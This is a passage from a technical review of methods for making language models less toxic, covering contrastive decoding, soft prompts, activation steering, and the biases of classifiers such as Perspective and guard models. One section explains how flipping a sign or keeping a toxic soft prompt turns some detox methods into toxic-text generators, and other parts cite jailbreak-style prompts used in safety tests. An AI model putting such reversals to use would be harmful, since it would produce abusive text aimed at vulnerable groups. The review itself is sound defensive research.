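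As α increased, safety rose at first and then fell, and Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. They think a larger α suppresses good tokens along with bad ones. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, an earlier version by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also tested Mistral 7B on two kinds of prompt designed to get around safety training. Harmless answers rose from 21% to 75% for one kind and from 44% to 96% for the other.

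These tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether its language is toxic. A rude refusal could count as harmless, and the tests might never elicit an ordinary sentence with an implicit insult.

### Reversing the direction

Niu and colleagues point out that changing one sign would make DetoxiGen produce toxic text instead of avoiding it. The program would add $\alpha(P_{\mathrm{DE}}-P_{\mathrm{GEN}})$ instead of $\alpha(P_{\mathrm{GEN}}-P_{\mathrm{DE}})$. The paper presents this change as a way to write in any desired style and gives no results for toxicity. Contrastive conditioning could be reversed by swapping its two contexts. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that their method "can be trivially applied to increase toxicity", but consider the added risk small because other methods already allow it.

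Liu and colleagues tested such a reversal on tone, using openings that GPT-2 Large continued positively about half the time. DExperts made 94% of the continuations positive with α = 3.2 and 4% with α = −3.2. Values of α in between gave a smooth range of results. The control was weaker when it had to work against the tone of the opening. DExperts made 36% of the continuations positive on openings that had always led to negative text, and 64% negative on openings that had nearly always led to positive text.

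Only some methods leave behind a prompt that elicits toxic text. DisCup produces only the prompt for harmless text, although someone could train the opposite prompt by swapping the classifier's labels. Qian and Yan advise deleting the prefixes for offensive replies after training, since the finished system doesn't use them. DetoxiGen and contrastive conditioning have to keep the toxic prompt because they use it to generate each word. Anyone who has DetoxiGen's soft prompt and its model can generate toxic text by leaving out the subtraction.

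## How far toxicity classifiers can be trusted

Researchers use toxicity classifiers to steer models and to judge the results, and they build datasets like ToxiGen to improve the classifiers. If a classifier flags harmless sentences about Muslims, a model steered with it will avoid the subject, and the same classifier will then score the model's output as less toxic. If the training labels contain the same error, retraining the classifier will reproduce it.

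### False alarms and missed insults

Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests, according to Hartmann and colleagues' review of 241 papers that used or studied the service. Later research found that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses implicit hate that takes background knowledge to recognise. Its errors also vary between languages; one insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

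Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that raters who don't know African-American English often mislabel it as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels learns to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse, just as it does with the names of frequently abused groups.

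### How much do raters agree?

A classifier can't match human judgement more closely than people match one another. Fleiss' kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

*P* is the share of rater pairs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Hartvigsen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.46 for ToxiGen's 792 test statements. All three raters agreed on 55.2% of the statements, and exactly two agreed on 38.2%. When exactly two agree, one of the three pairs matches, so *P* is 0.552 + 0.382/3, or 0.68. With a kappa of 0.46, $P_e$ is therefore about 0.41.

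This is typical of the field. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) reports 0.48 on a similar scale when people rated machine-written text.

The result also depends on who rates the text. Of the 51 people who rated ToxiGen's statements, 29 described themselves as white, five as Black, three as LGBTQ+ and two as Asian, so most ratings must have come from people outside the group a statement was about. But members of the same group also disagree. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African-American English rated texts from the web. They agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect (a kappa of 0.75), but no better than chance on whether it portrayed the dialect or its speakers in a stereotypical or harmful way (−0.02).

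Most datasets reduce such disagreements to one label per text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a toxicity score should instead reflect how much people agree, so that contested cases stay visible.

### What a detoxified model loses

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind studied how errors in toxicity classifiers affect the language models they are used to detoxify. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and tried to make it less toxic in three ways: removing web pages with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtering its outputs with a second classifier that chose among up to four candidates, and steering it with PPLM. On harmless prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.05 with the output filter alone and to 0.01 with all three methods. Human raters confirmed that the text was less toxic.

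High Perspective scores became unreliable after strong detoxification. People judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This is partly because a classifier's flags are less often correct when toxic text is rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 80% of the toxic texts and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, so 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification leaves only five toxic texts, the same classifier flags four of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only 17% of the flagged texts are toxic. The easiest way to lower the toxicity score further is then to suppress the harmless texts that the classifier flags.

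Welbl and colleagues also measured the model's average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Training on only the 22% of documents that passed the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the web pages with the lowest toxicity scores and by 0.90 on those with the highest. The model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for those about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans.

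Classifier bias can also make a model look more biased than it is. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts for the strictly filtered model, toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect saw no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04.

Filtering the training data changes the weights. With a frozen model and a filter on its output, the same bias can be almost invisible in the loss. Suppose the original model gives a text *x* of *n* tokens the probability *p(x)*, and the filter accepts it with probability *a(x)*, which is never below some minimum ε. If *Z* is the overall acceptance rate, the filtered system produces the text with probability

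$$q(x)=\frac{a(x)\,p(x)}{Z}\ge\varepsilon\,p(x)$$

because *Z* can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by *n* shows that the loss per token can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that discards 99% of all texts about women has an ε of 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.046, which raises perplexity by at most about 5%. A steered model may therefore have nearly stopped writing about a group even if its perplexity has risen only slightly.

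### African-American English under steering

Xu and colleagues tried training GPT-2 Medium further on harmless comments and steering it during decoding with methods including PPLM and GeDi. They evaluated these methods on harmless tweets in African-American English, each paired with an equivalent in white-aligned English, and on 1,000 harmless tweets that named minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that named minority groups.

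Stronger steering widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on white-aligned English. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With GeDi at the strongest setting Xu and colleagues plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. This ratio exaggerates the practical difference, since such strong steering gives very low probabilities to many ordinary words. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the researchers used a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

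People also compared continuations from plain GPT-2 and the detoxified versions, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but when the prompt was in African-American English, every method was more likely than plain GPT-2 to change the subject. People chose GeDi's continuations as better at staying on topic half as often with these prompts as with white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels that all these methods learn from, and expect steering with prompts to show it too. They didn't test that explanation by correcting the labels. *Not Safe for All* (2026) comes closer to such a test, using filters that check requests to image generators. The filters penalized requests in five non-standard varieties of English, such as Jamaican and Indian English, compared with the same requests in standard English. Training on a balanced mix of dialects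 removed the penalty, which supports the view that the data caused it.

Other recent studies find the same bias in the filters that companies and researchers use to prepare training data. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep white-aligned English than African-American English. In C4, a large collection of web text, a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had labelled as African-American English. The 37% figure is rough, because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked.

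The bias may also affect later stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in African-American English. These results concern filters and reward models, so they don't show how much a current chatbot loses when someone steers it away from toxicity.

### When the guide is also the judge

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, both to select their training data and to measure their results. They had a language model rewrite hateful statements in several harmless versions. For each statement, they kept the version that best combined similarity to the original with a low Detoxify score, then trained other models on the rewritten text. The toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL fell from 0.42 to 0.18. However, a veiled insult that Detoxify misses could pass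 both the selection and the test. Toxicity probably fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Welbl and colleagues filtered text with a classifier trained on Civil Comments and measured toxicity with Perspective. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also used Civil Comments in a public competition, so the two classifiers may well share blind spots.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove text from training data, and how researchers then used the same tool to grade the finished models. If the filter removed harmless writing by gay or Black people, a reader could not tell from a model's low toxicity score that this writing was missing from its training data.

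### A measuring instrument that kept changing

Jigsaw didn't number the versions of Perspective as it retrained the model, so researchers couldn't tell which version had produced a score. Pozzobon and colleagues showed how this affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, they rescored the texts that the models had already generated. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, which shifted the rank of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place on the same texts.

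Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Rescoring only the continuations doesn't fully fix the problem, because the prompts were also sorted into toxic and harmless using old scores.

It was never entirely clear what Perspective measured. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, raters were told that either condition was enough. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention.

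As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but will shut down in less than a month. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or larger quotas only until February and offers users no direct help in moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores will remain available, but nobody will be able to score a new model's text with Perspective. To compare a new method with an old one, researchers will have to score the output of both with another classifier, which is possible only if the old method's output is public or someone can generate it again.

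The obvious replacements for Perspective have similar weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its "latest" version can change without a change of name, as Perspective did.

### Retraining classifiers on ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues retrained HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa on ToxiGen and tested them on three collections of human-written text. SocialBiasFrames consists of social media posts and ImplicitHateCorpus of tweets. In DynaHate, people wrote statements to trick a classifier. The table shows AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

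| Classifier and test set | Before | ALICE text | Top-k text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa, SocialBiasFrames | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

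Machine-written text helped the classifiers recognise human-written hate, but they were still far from reliable. With an AUC of 0.71, HateBERT ranks a harmless post as more toxic than a toxic one in 29% of pairs.

The ALICE and top-k training sets were the same size, and neither consistently produced better classifiers for human-written text. Combining them usually gave the best results, but it also doubled the amount of training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues didn't compare ToxiGen with an equal amount of new human-written text, so machine generation may have helped mainly by supplying more data.

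The gains on ToxiGen's own test statements were much larger. On the ALICE statements, HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after training on text from top-k sampling and to 1.00 after training on ALICE text. On the top-k statements, it rose from 0.72 to 0.80 after training on ALICE text and to 0.95 after training on top-k text. Training helped most on statements generated by the same method as the training text, so retraining on one attack gives only partial protection against other text.

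The score of 1.00 is suspiciously high, because the training labels came from the prompts and often disagreed with the raters. In the larger sample of ALICE statements, 66.9% of those from toxic prompts were toxic and 93.2% of those from harmless prompts were harmless. Assume equal numbers of both kinds of prompt and ignore the few ambiguous statements. Then 91% of the toxic statements came from toxic prompts and 74% of the harmless ones came from harmless prompts. A classifier that reproduced the prompt labels perfectly would have an AUC of

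$$\frac{0.91+0.74}{2}\approx0.82$$

against the raters' judgements. To reach 1.00, HateBERT would have had to correct every consequential error in the labels that it learned from. The result is easier to explain if the test used prompt labels too, and Hartvigsen and colleagues' description of the experiment leaves this open. The three human-written collections have their own labels, so they provide better evidence.

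By the same calculation, about 85% of the toxic top-k statements and 68% of the harmless ones have the right label. A classifier with enough data could still learn which statements are more toxic if the errors were random, but they have a pattern. Many of the wrongly labelled statements are harmless sentences that GPT-3 generated from hostile examples, and they may share those examples' subjects or phrasing. A classifier could learn to treat that phrasing as toxic, which would bring back the false alarms that ToxiGen was meant to prevent. AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a retrained classifier would raise at the threshold a website would use.

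More recent evidence is indirect. In the REFORM experiments, retraining a reward model on machine-written errors made it more robust, even though people hadn't labelled the new responses. Shao and colleagues' rewritten text also seems to have made models less toxic, although the reservation about Detoxify applies here too. Neither result shows how well today's models could write a new ToxiGen, or whether its labels would be more accurate than the original's.

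### Soft prompts as classifiers

Prompt tuning offers a cheaper way to build a toxicity classifier. He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, trained soft prompts that made frozen T5 and GPT-2 models answer "Yes" or "No" when given a post to classify. They used five collections of posts, balanced between toxic and harmless, and trained a separate prompt for each. Their measure was F1, which here combines the share of flagged posts that are toxic (precision) with the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags (recall):

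$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Calling every post toxic gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test. Across five collections, Perspective averaged 0.69 and T5-Base with a soft prompt averaged 0.81. The soft prompts had an advantage because they learned each collection's own definition of toxicity. Perspective still beat all of them on one collection, and GPT-2 Medium scored only 0.02 on another.

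The prompts needed little training data. On four of the collections, T5-Base averaged 0.76 after training on 500 posts from each, compared with 0.80 after training on all available posts and 0.74 for Perspective.

But the prompts were poor at judging other collections. When He and colleagues tested each T5-Base prompt on the four collections it hadn't been trained on, F1 ranged from 0.30 to 0.73 and averaged 0.55. They suggest that a prompt trained on a narrow definition of toxicity transfers badly, and the prompt from the most varied collection did transfer best. Transfer isn't always poor, since the soft prompts that Janusko and colleagues trained on shopping conversations carried over fairly well to ToxiGen.

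He et al. also examined the 20 mistakes that T5-Base made on tweets about the 2020 US election. They attributed half to wrong labels in the dataset and some of the others to implicit toxicity. A soft prompt makes it easy to adapt a classifier to a new definition of toxicity, but the classifier also learns from errors in the labels.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use language models as judges, including *guard models*, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and Zou, Llama 3.1 8B separated ToxiGen's toxic and harmless sentences almost perfectly. But ToxiGen had been public for two years when Meta released that model, so the model may have been trained on those sentences.

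Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guard models on sentences from the web. Each has about 8 billion weights. All three flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people (those who aren't transgender), and sentences about women more often than sentences about men:

| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
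|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged, so they are far higher than they would be for ordinary text. One filter was a list of sexual words, so the sentences about different groups may also differ in content. For example, among the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% and the list matched 99.3%. Those sentences were probably mostly sexual, so Llama Guard's flags don't necessarily reflect a prejudice against Central Americans.

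Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. This figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still keep it.

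The guard models also disagreed. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and the other two. They disagreed partly because they flag different kinds of content. Among sentences that none of the older filters had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy. The share of text that Llama Guard labels unsafe is therefore a toxicity rate only if the researcher counts just the relevant categories.

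Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open models whose version stays fixed. Guard models with downloadable weights fit the second option. These models also take a written definition of harm as part of the prompt, so two studies can use the same model and still measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the prompts and settings they give to a judge model.

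## Comparison with plain instructions and newer methods

Researchers built GeDi, DExperts and DisCup for models that only continue text. Someone using a model trained to follow instructions can ask it to avoid toxic language. That takes no classifier, no further training and no access to the model's internals, so a more complicated method has to do clearly better to be worth the extra work.

### Asking the model

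*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared the two approaches on Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and MPT 7B, open models with both a base version and an instruction-trained version. Each method wrote one continuation for each of 50 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Three people rated every continuation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less toxic text.

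The plain instruction was "Continue the text Make the output nontoxic", and a second version added two worked examples. The decoding methods included FUDGE and NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic drafts a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores the drafts with a classifier.

| Model | No control | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Instruction | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 6.48 | 7.38 | 7.42 | not tested | not tested |
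| Mistral Instruct | not reported | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Falcon, base | 6.36 | 7.12 | 6.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Falcon Instruct | not reported | not reported | not reported | 7.69 | 7.76 |
| MPT, base | 6.24 | 7.26 | 7.40 | not tested | not tested |
| MPT Instruct | not reported | not reported | not reported | 7.83 | 7.70 |

The instruction did better than every decoding method, and with Mistral Instruct it came close to the 7.92 for Ashok's handwritten continuations. Fluency was about the same. Mistral Instruct is the only model in the table with results for both approaches, and the gap between them, 0.38 points, is slightly smaller than the average standard deviation of the toxicity scores (0.43). But instructions also did better on positive tone (8.11 against 7.53 for the better decoder) and on keeping to world news (7.89 against 7.21).

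The instruction seems to matter more than the extra training. Without any instruction, when a classifier picked the best of several beam-search candidates, Mistral Instruct scored 6.56, below the base model's 6.84.

Some of the instruction's success may come from refusals, which are harmless and fluent but don't continue the text. In one published example with a vulgar opening, the instructed model apologised and offered to help with something else, while FUDGE and NeuroLogic produced more vulgar text. The decoders may also have suffered from a weak classifier, trained on labels from GPT-3.5.

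Instructions worked less well for counting. When Ashok and Póczos asked Mistral Instruct for exactly five words, it produced five 12% of the time, and it never produced exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic produced exactly two sentences every time, while the instruction did so 92% of the time.

Few comparisons with plain instructions have tested soft prompts. Ashok and Póczos tried prefix tuning to control tone, but dropped it because it took a lot of compute and didn't work. In chat models, the two opposing soft prompts of Adversarial Contrastive Decoding worked better than a written safety instruction, most clearly in models with little safety training. Learned prompts may therefore add little to a model that already follows such instructions well.

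### Instructions to a base model

Ashok and Póczos remark that prompting is less powerful on small base models like GPT-2, but they didn't test this. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested it in *UNIDETOX* by placing a safety instruction in front of statements from ToxiGen and having four base models write 25 continuations of each. They used two versions of the instruction. The short one asked for respectful, neutral and safe text, and the long one also listed what to avoid, including racist and sexist content.

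The table shows the toxicity probability Detoxify gave to statements about people with disabilities. DExperts here uses only a toxic model, without an expert. UniDetox is Lu and colleagues' own method.

| Base model | No steering | Short instruction | Long instruction | DExperts | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
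| Falcon 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The instructions helped only OPT. Some of the increases in toxicity may be due to the choice of classifier, since Falcon's rate under Perspective was slightly lower with the short instruction (0.32) than without it (0.35). But neither classifier shows a clear benefit for the other three models. A base model treats an instruction as the start of a document rather than a request, and listing things to avoid may make them more likely to appear.

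Training a model to follow instructions doesn't always fix this. On the same statements, Llama 2 Chat had a toxicity probability of 0.26 without an instruction, 0.27 with the short one and 0.26 with the long one. Ashok and Póczos put their request after the opening and marked it as an instruction, while Lu and colleagues put theirs before the text. This difference may matter, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

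### UniDetox: text that detoxifies other models

UniDetox changes a model's weights, so it doesn't steer a frozen model, but it begins with contrastive decoding. Lu and colleagues first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 hateful sentences. They then generated new text, scoring each possible token by

$$s(x_t)=\log P_{\text{base}}(x_t)-\log P_{\text{toxic}}(x_t)$$

and sampling from the softmax of the scores. This makes a token's probability proportional to $P_{\text{base}}/P_{\text{toxic}}$. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.40 and token B 0.10, while the toxic copy gives them 0.50 and 0.05. The ratios are 0.8 and 2, so if these are the only options, the program picks B 71% of the time. To keep the text readable, it considers only tokens that the base model finds at least a tenth as likely as its favourite.

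Lu and colleagues generated 640 passages of up to 256 tokens this way and trained each model on them. The passages they published read like ordinary news and blog posts, on subjects such as football coaching and motorcycle tours. A first-order approximation explains why such text might reduce toxicity:

$$s(x)\approx(\theta_{\text{base}}-\theta_{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_{\text{base}}(x)$$

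The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on *x* moves the weights, so a high score means that this training moves the model away from its toxic copy.

The result is plain text, so a developer can use it to train a model with a different vocabulary. Preparing all four models took about 4.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 23.5 hours for DExperts.

However, the low toxicity in the table was achieved with the higher of two learning rates, which also made the text less varied and lowered Llama 2's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.3%. In one example, GPT-2 XL and OPT continued a statement with the same words about a new study, so the models had evidently picked up stock phrases from the passages.

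It is also unclear how much the contrastive step contributes. At the lower learning rate, toxicity probability was 0.39 for Falcon and 0.45 for Llama 2. Training on ordinary GPT-2 text at that rate gave almost the same results, 0.40 and 0.47. Lu and colleagues didn't try ordinary text at the higher rate.

### Activation steering against a carefully written prompt

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, gave written prompts a better chance. They tried many wordings and kept the one that produced the least toxic text while remaining coherent. The winner contains four strict rules and demands text suitable for children. They compared it with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the values in one of the model's hidden layers:

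$$\tilde h_t=h_t+m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

Here $h_t$ holds the layer's values at token *t*, *v* is a direction associated with toxic text, and α sets the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from toxicity. $m_t$ is 1 if the program steers that token and 0 otherwise.

Eshraghi and colleagues found *v* with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's values into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. They compared 200 toxic texts with 200 neutral ones and combined the ten features most characteristic of the toxic texts.

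Steering every token damages the writing. It raised Gemma 2 2B's perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2 when the model answered ordinary instructions. CLABS, a method by Eshraghi and colleagues, therefore steers only a set share of the tokens. It is more likely to steer a token when the model's internal state is far from the desired direction, especially if it has been far off for about the last five tokens.

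When half the tokens were steered, choosing them with CLABS lowered Gemma's average toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.12 when they were chosen at random. Perplexity was 8.6 with CLABS, close to the unsteered 8.4, and 9.8 with random selection. Without its memory of recent tokens, CLABS still lowered toxicity by 0.21, so most of the benefit came from the current token.

CLABS also reduced toxicity more than the written safety prompt did, except when it could steer very few tokens. The prompt also made ordinary answers worse. Two language models compared Gemma's answers to 200 everyday instructions with and without each method. They preferred the answers with the prompt 42% and 46% of the time, and the answers with CLABS 56% of the time when it steered half the tokens. It isn't clear why suppressing toxicity would improve everyday answers.

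Eshraghi and colleagues used base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which haven't been through the training that makes a list of rules effective. The prompts they describe are all directives and include no example sentences, although examples suit a base model better. Their conclusion that any method that beats these prompts improves on what prompt engineering can achieve is therefore too strong. Their results, like Lu and colleagues', support using other methods on base models but don't contradict the success of plain instructions on instruction-trained ones.

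### SASA and a method without training

For their decoder SASA, Ko and colleagues calculated the boundary between toxic and harmless text from the model's average internal vectors for harmless and toxic comments, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and their spread, Σ. The position of a text with vector *g* relative to the boundary is

$$m=\frac{w^{\top}(g-b)}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

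A positive *m* means the text falls on the harmless side. SASA computes *m* for the text with each candidate token added, and a softmax turns these values into weights π that add up to 1. The new probability of a token is proportional to $P(x)\,e^{\beta\pi(x)}$. Because the weights are small, β has to be large. At β = 100, the probability of a token with a weight of 0.06 is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to that of a token with a weight of 0.04. Ko and colleagues prove that, for each token, this rule best balances a high average weight against staying close to the original probabilities, but their proof doesn't extend to the finished text.

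*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* describes TIDE, which adjusts the embeddings of the user's own prompt, separately for each prompt. The program writes a continuation and has a classifier score its toxicity, Φ. It then adds random noise to the embeddings *X* eight or sixteen times, writes a continuation each time and compares the scores:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

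Here $U_i$ is the noise, *N* is the number of attempts and μ is the size of the disturbance. The result *g* estimates the direction in which toxicity rises, so the program moves the embeddings the opposite way. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, which took 3.2 rounds on average for GPT-2 Large. The changes were so small that every embedding still decoded to its original token.

Scores from the original SASA and TIDE experiments aren't directly comparable, but the TIDE researchers also ran SASA and RAD, the method with a separate reward model, on the same models and prompts. They used 1,199 prompts that had drawn toxic text from older models, with 25 continuations each at a temperature of 1, and scored them all with Perspective. SASA and RAD have β = 100 here:

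| Model and method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.912 | 0.991 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, RAD | 0.366 | 0.226 | 12.2 |
| GPT-2 Large, SASA | 0.448 | 0.443 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, TIDE | 0.324 | 0.000 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, no steering | 0.589 | 0.637 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, RAD | 0.481 | 0.492 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, SASA | 0.558 | 0.595 | 6.9 |
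| Qwen3 4B, TIDE | 0.233 | 0.000 | 7.9 |

RAD reduced toxicity more than SASA on both models, whereas Ko and colleagues found the opposite on Llama 2. Steering at the same β can differ in strength between the two methods, but on GPT-2, SASA's output had both higher toxicity and higher perplexity than RAD's.

At a temperature of 0.1, SASA lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity over three continuations only slightly, from 0.591 to 0.579. Low temperatures increase the advantage of higher-scoring tokens. A token whose raw score is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. SASA's correction is then usually too small to change which token is chosen.

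TIDE's toxicity probability of zero is less impressive than it looks, because Perspective both guides the search and scores the result. The search also stops at 0.5, the same threshold that defines a toxic text. At a temperature of 1, the program averages the scores of eight continuations before checking the threshold, and the average can be below 0.5 even when one continuation is toxic. It would therefore be surprising if none of the roughly 30,000 texts were toxic, unless the reported scores are also averages.

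A more informative check used Detoxify to score text generated at a temperature of 0.1. At similar perplexity, expected maximum toxicity for Qwen3 was 0.091 with TIDE and 0.237 with RAD. The difference was much smaller for GPT-2 (0.114 with TIDE and 0.121 with RAD) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 and 0.127).

### Access and running costs

In the table, a run is one pass through the main model to predict one token. Each figure for TIDE is the number of continuations per round multiplied by the average number of rounds at low temperature.

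| Method | Access while writing | Preparation | Runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or example sentences | text | none | 1 |
| Best of *n* finished texts | text | a classifier | *n* |
| GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts | token probabilities | a classifier or two extra models | 1, plus runs of the extra models |
| ALICE | token probabilities | a classifier | up to 10, plus up to 1,000 classifier runs |
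| Contrastive conditioning with written contexts | token probabilities | two texts | 3 |
| One soft prompt, as in DisCup | input embeddings | training with gradients | 1 |
| DetoxiGen | input embeddings, token probabilities | training with gradients | 2 |
| SASA | internal vectors, token probabilities | labelled comments | 1, plus up to 1 per candidate token |
| Activation steering | hidden layers | toxic and neutral texts | 1 |
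| PPLM | hidden layers, gradients | a small classifier | 3–10 forward and backward passes, plus ordinary runs |
| TIDE | input embeddings | none, but needs a toxicity scorer | about 15 to 54 |
| UniDetox | text (weights during training) | training with gradients | 1 |

The number of runs is only a rough guide to speed, because a graphics processor can do many runs at once. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIDE took an average of 9.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.0 second for RAD. Half the prompts took TIDE 3.3 seconds or less, but a few difficult ones raised the average. At a temperature of 1, TIDE needs eight times as many continuations per round.

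Extra models can also be slow. Ashok and Póczos tried to generate short ironic stories with FUDGE and NeuroLogic. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five, and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours.

### Models available only through a hosted interface

Companies often host a model and let customers send it text over the internet. If the interface accepts and returns only text, customers can't use soft prompts, SASA, PPLM, activation steering or TIDE. The TIDE paper describes the language model as a black box, but the method still has to feed it altered embeddings. Training a soft prompt on an open model doesn't help, because customers still can't send it to the hosted model.

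Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which were enough for DExperts and ALICE. But the customer's program then has to choose each token and send the lengthened text back, so a 200-token answer can take 200 requests. DExperts also requires the extra models to use the same vocabulary as the hosted model.

A customer with text-only access to a model can write instructions, supply examples, or request several answers and let a classifier choose. Welbl and colleagues' output filter, which chose among up to four candidates, reduced toxicity sharply. In Ashok and Póczos's tests, choosing among beam-search candidates helped much less, raising base Mistral's score only from 6.48 to 6.84. Beam search tends to produce near-copies, so separately sampled answers probably give a classifier a more varied choice.

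If a company lets customers train its model on their own text, those customers could also train it on UniDetox's passages. Lu and colleagues tested only open models of up to 7 billion weights, so it isn't known whether this would make a larger commercial model less toxic.

These restrictions apply to customers. The company itself can place a soft prompt in front of every request or steer the model's activations, and a customer who sees only the answers would have no direct way to tell.

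## What can be guaranteed about the output

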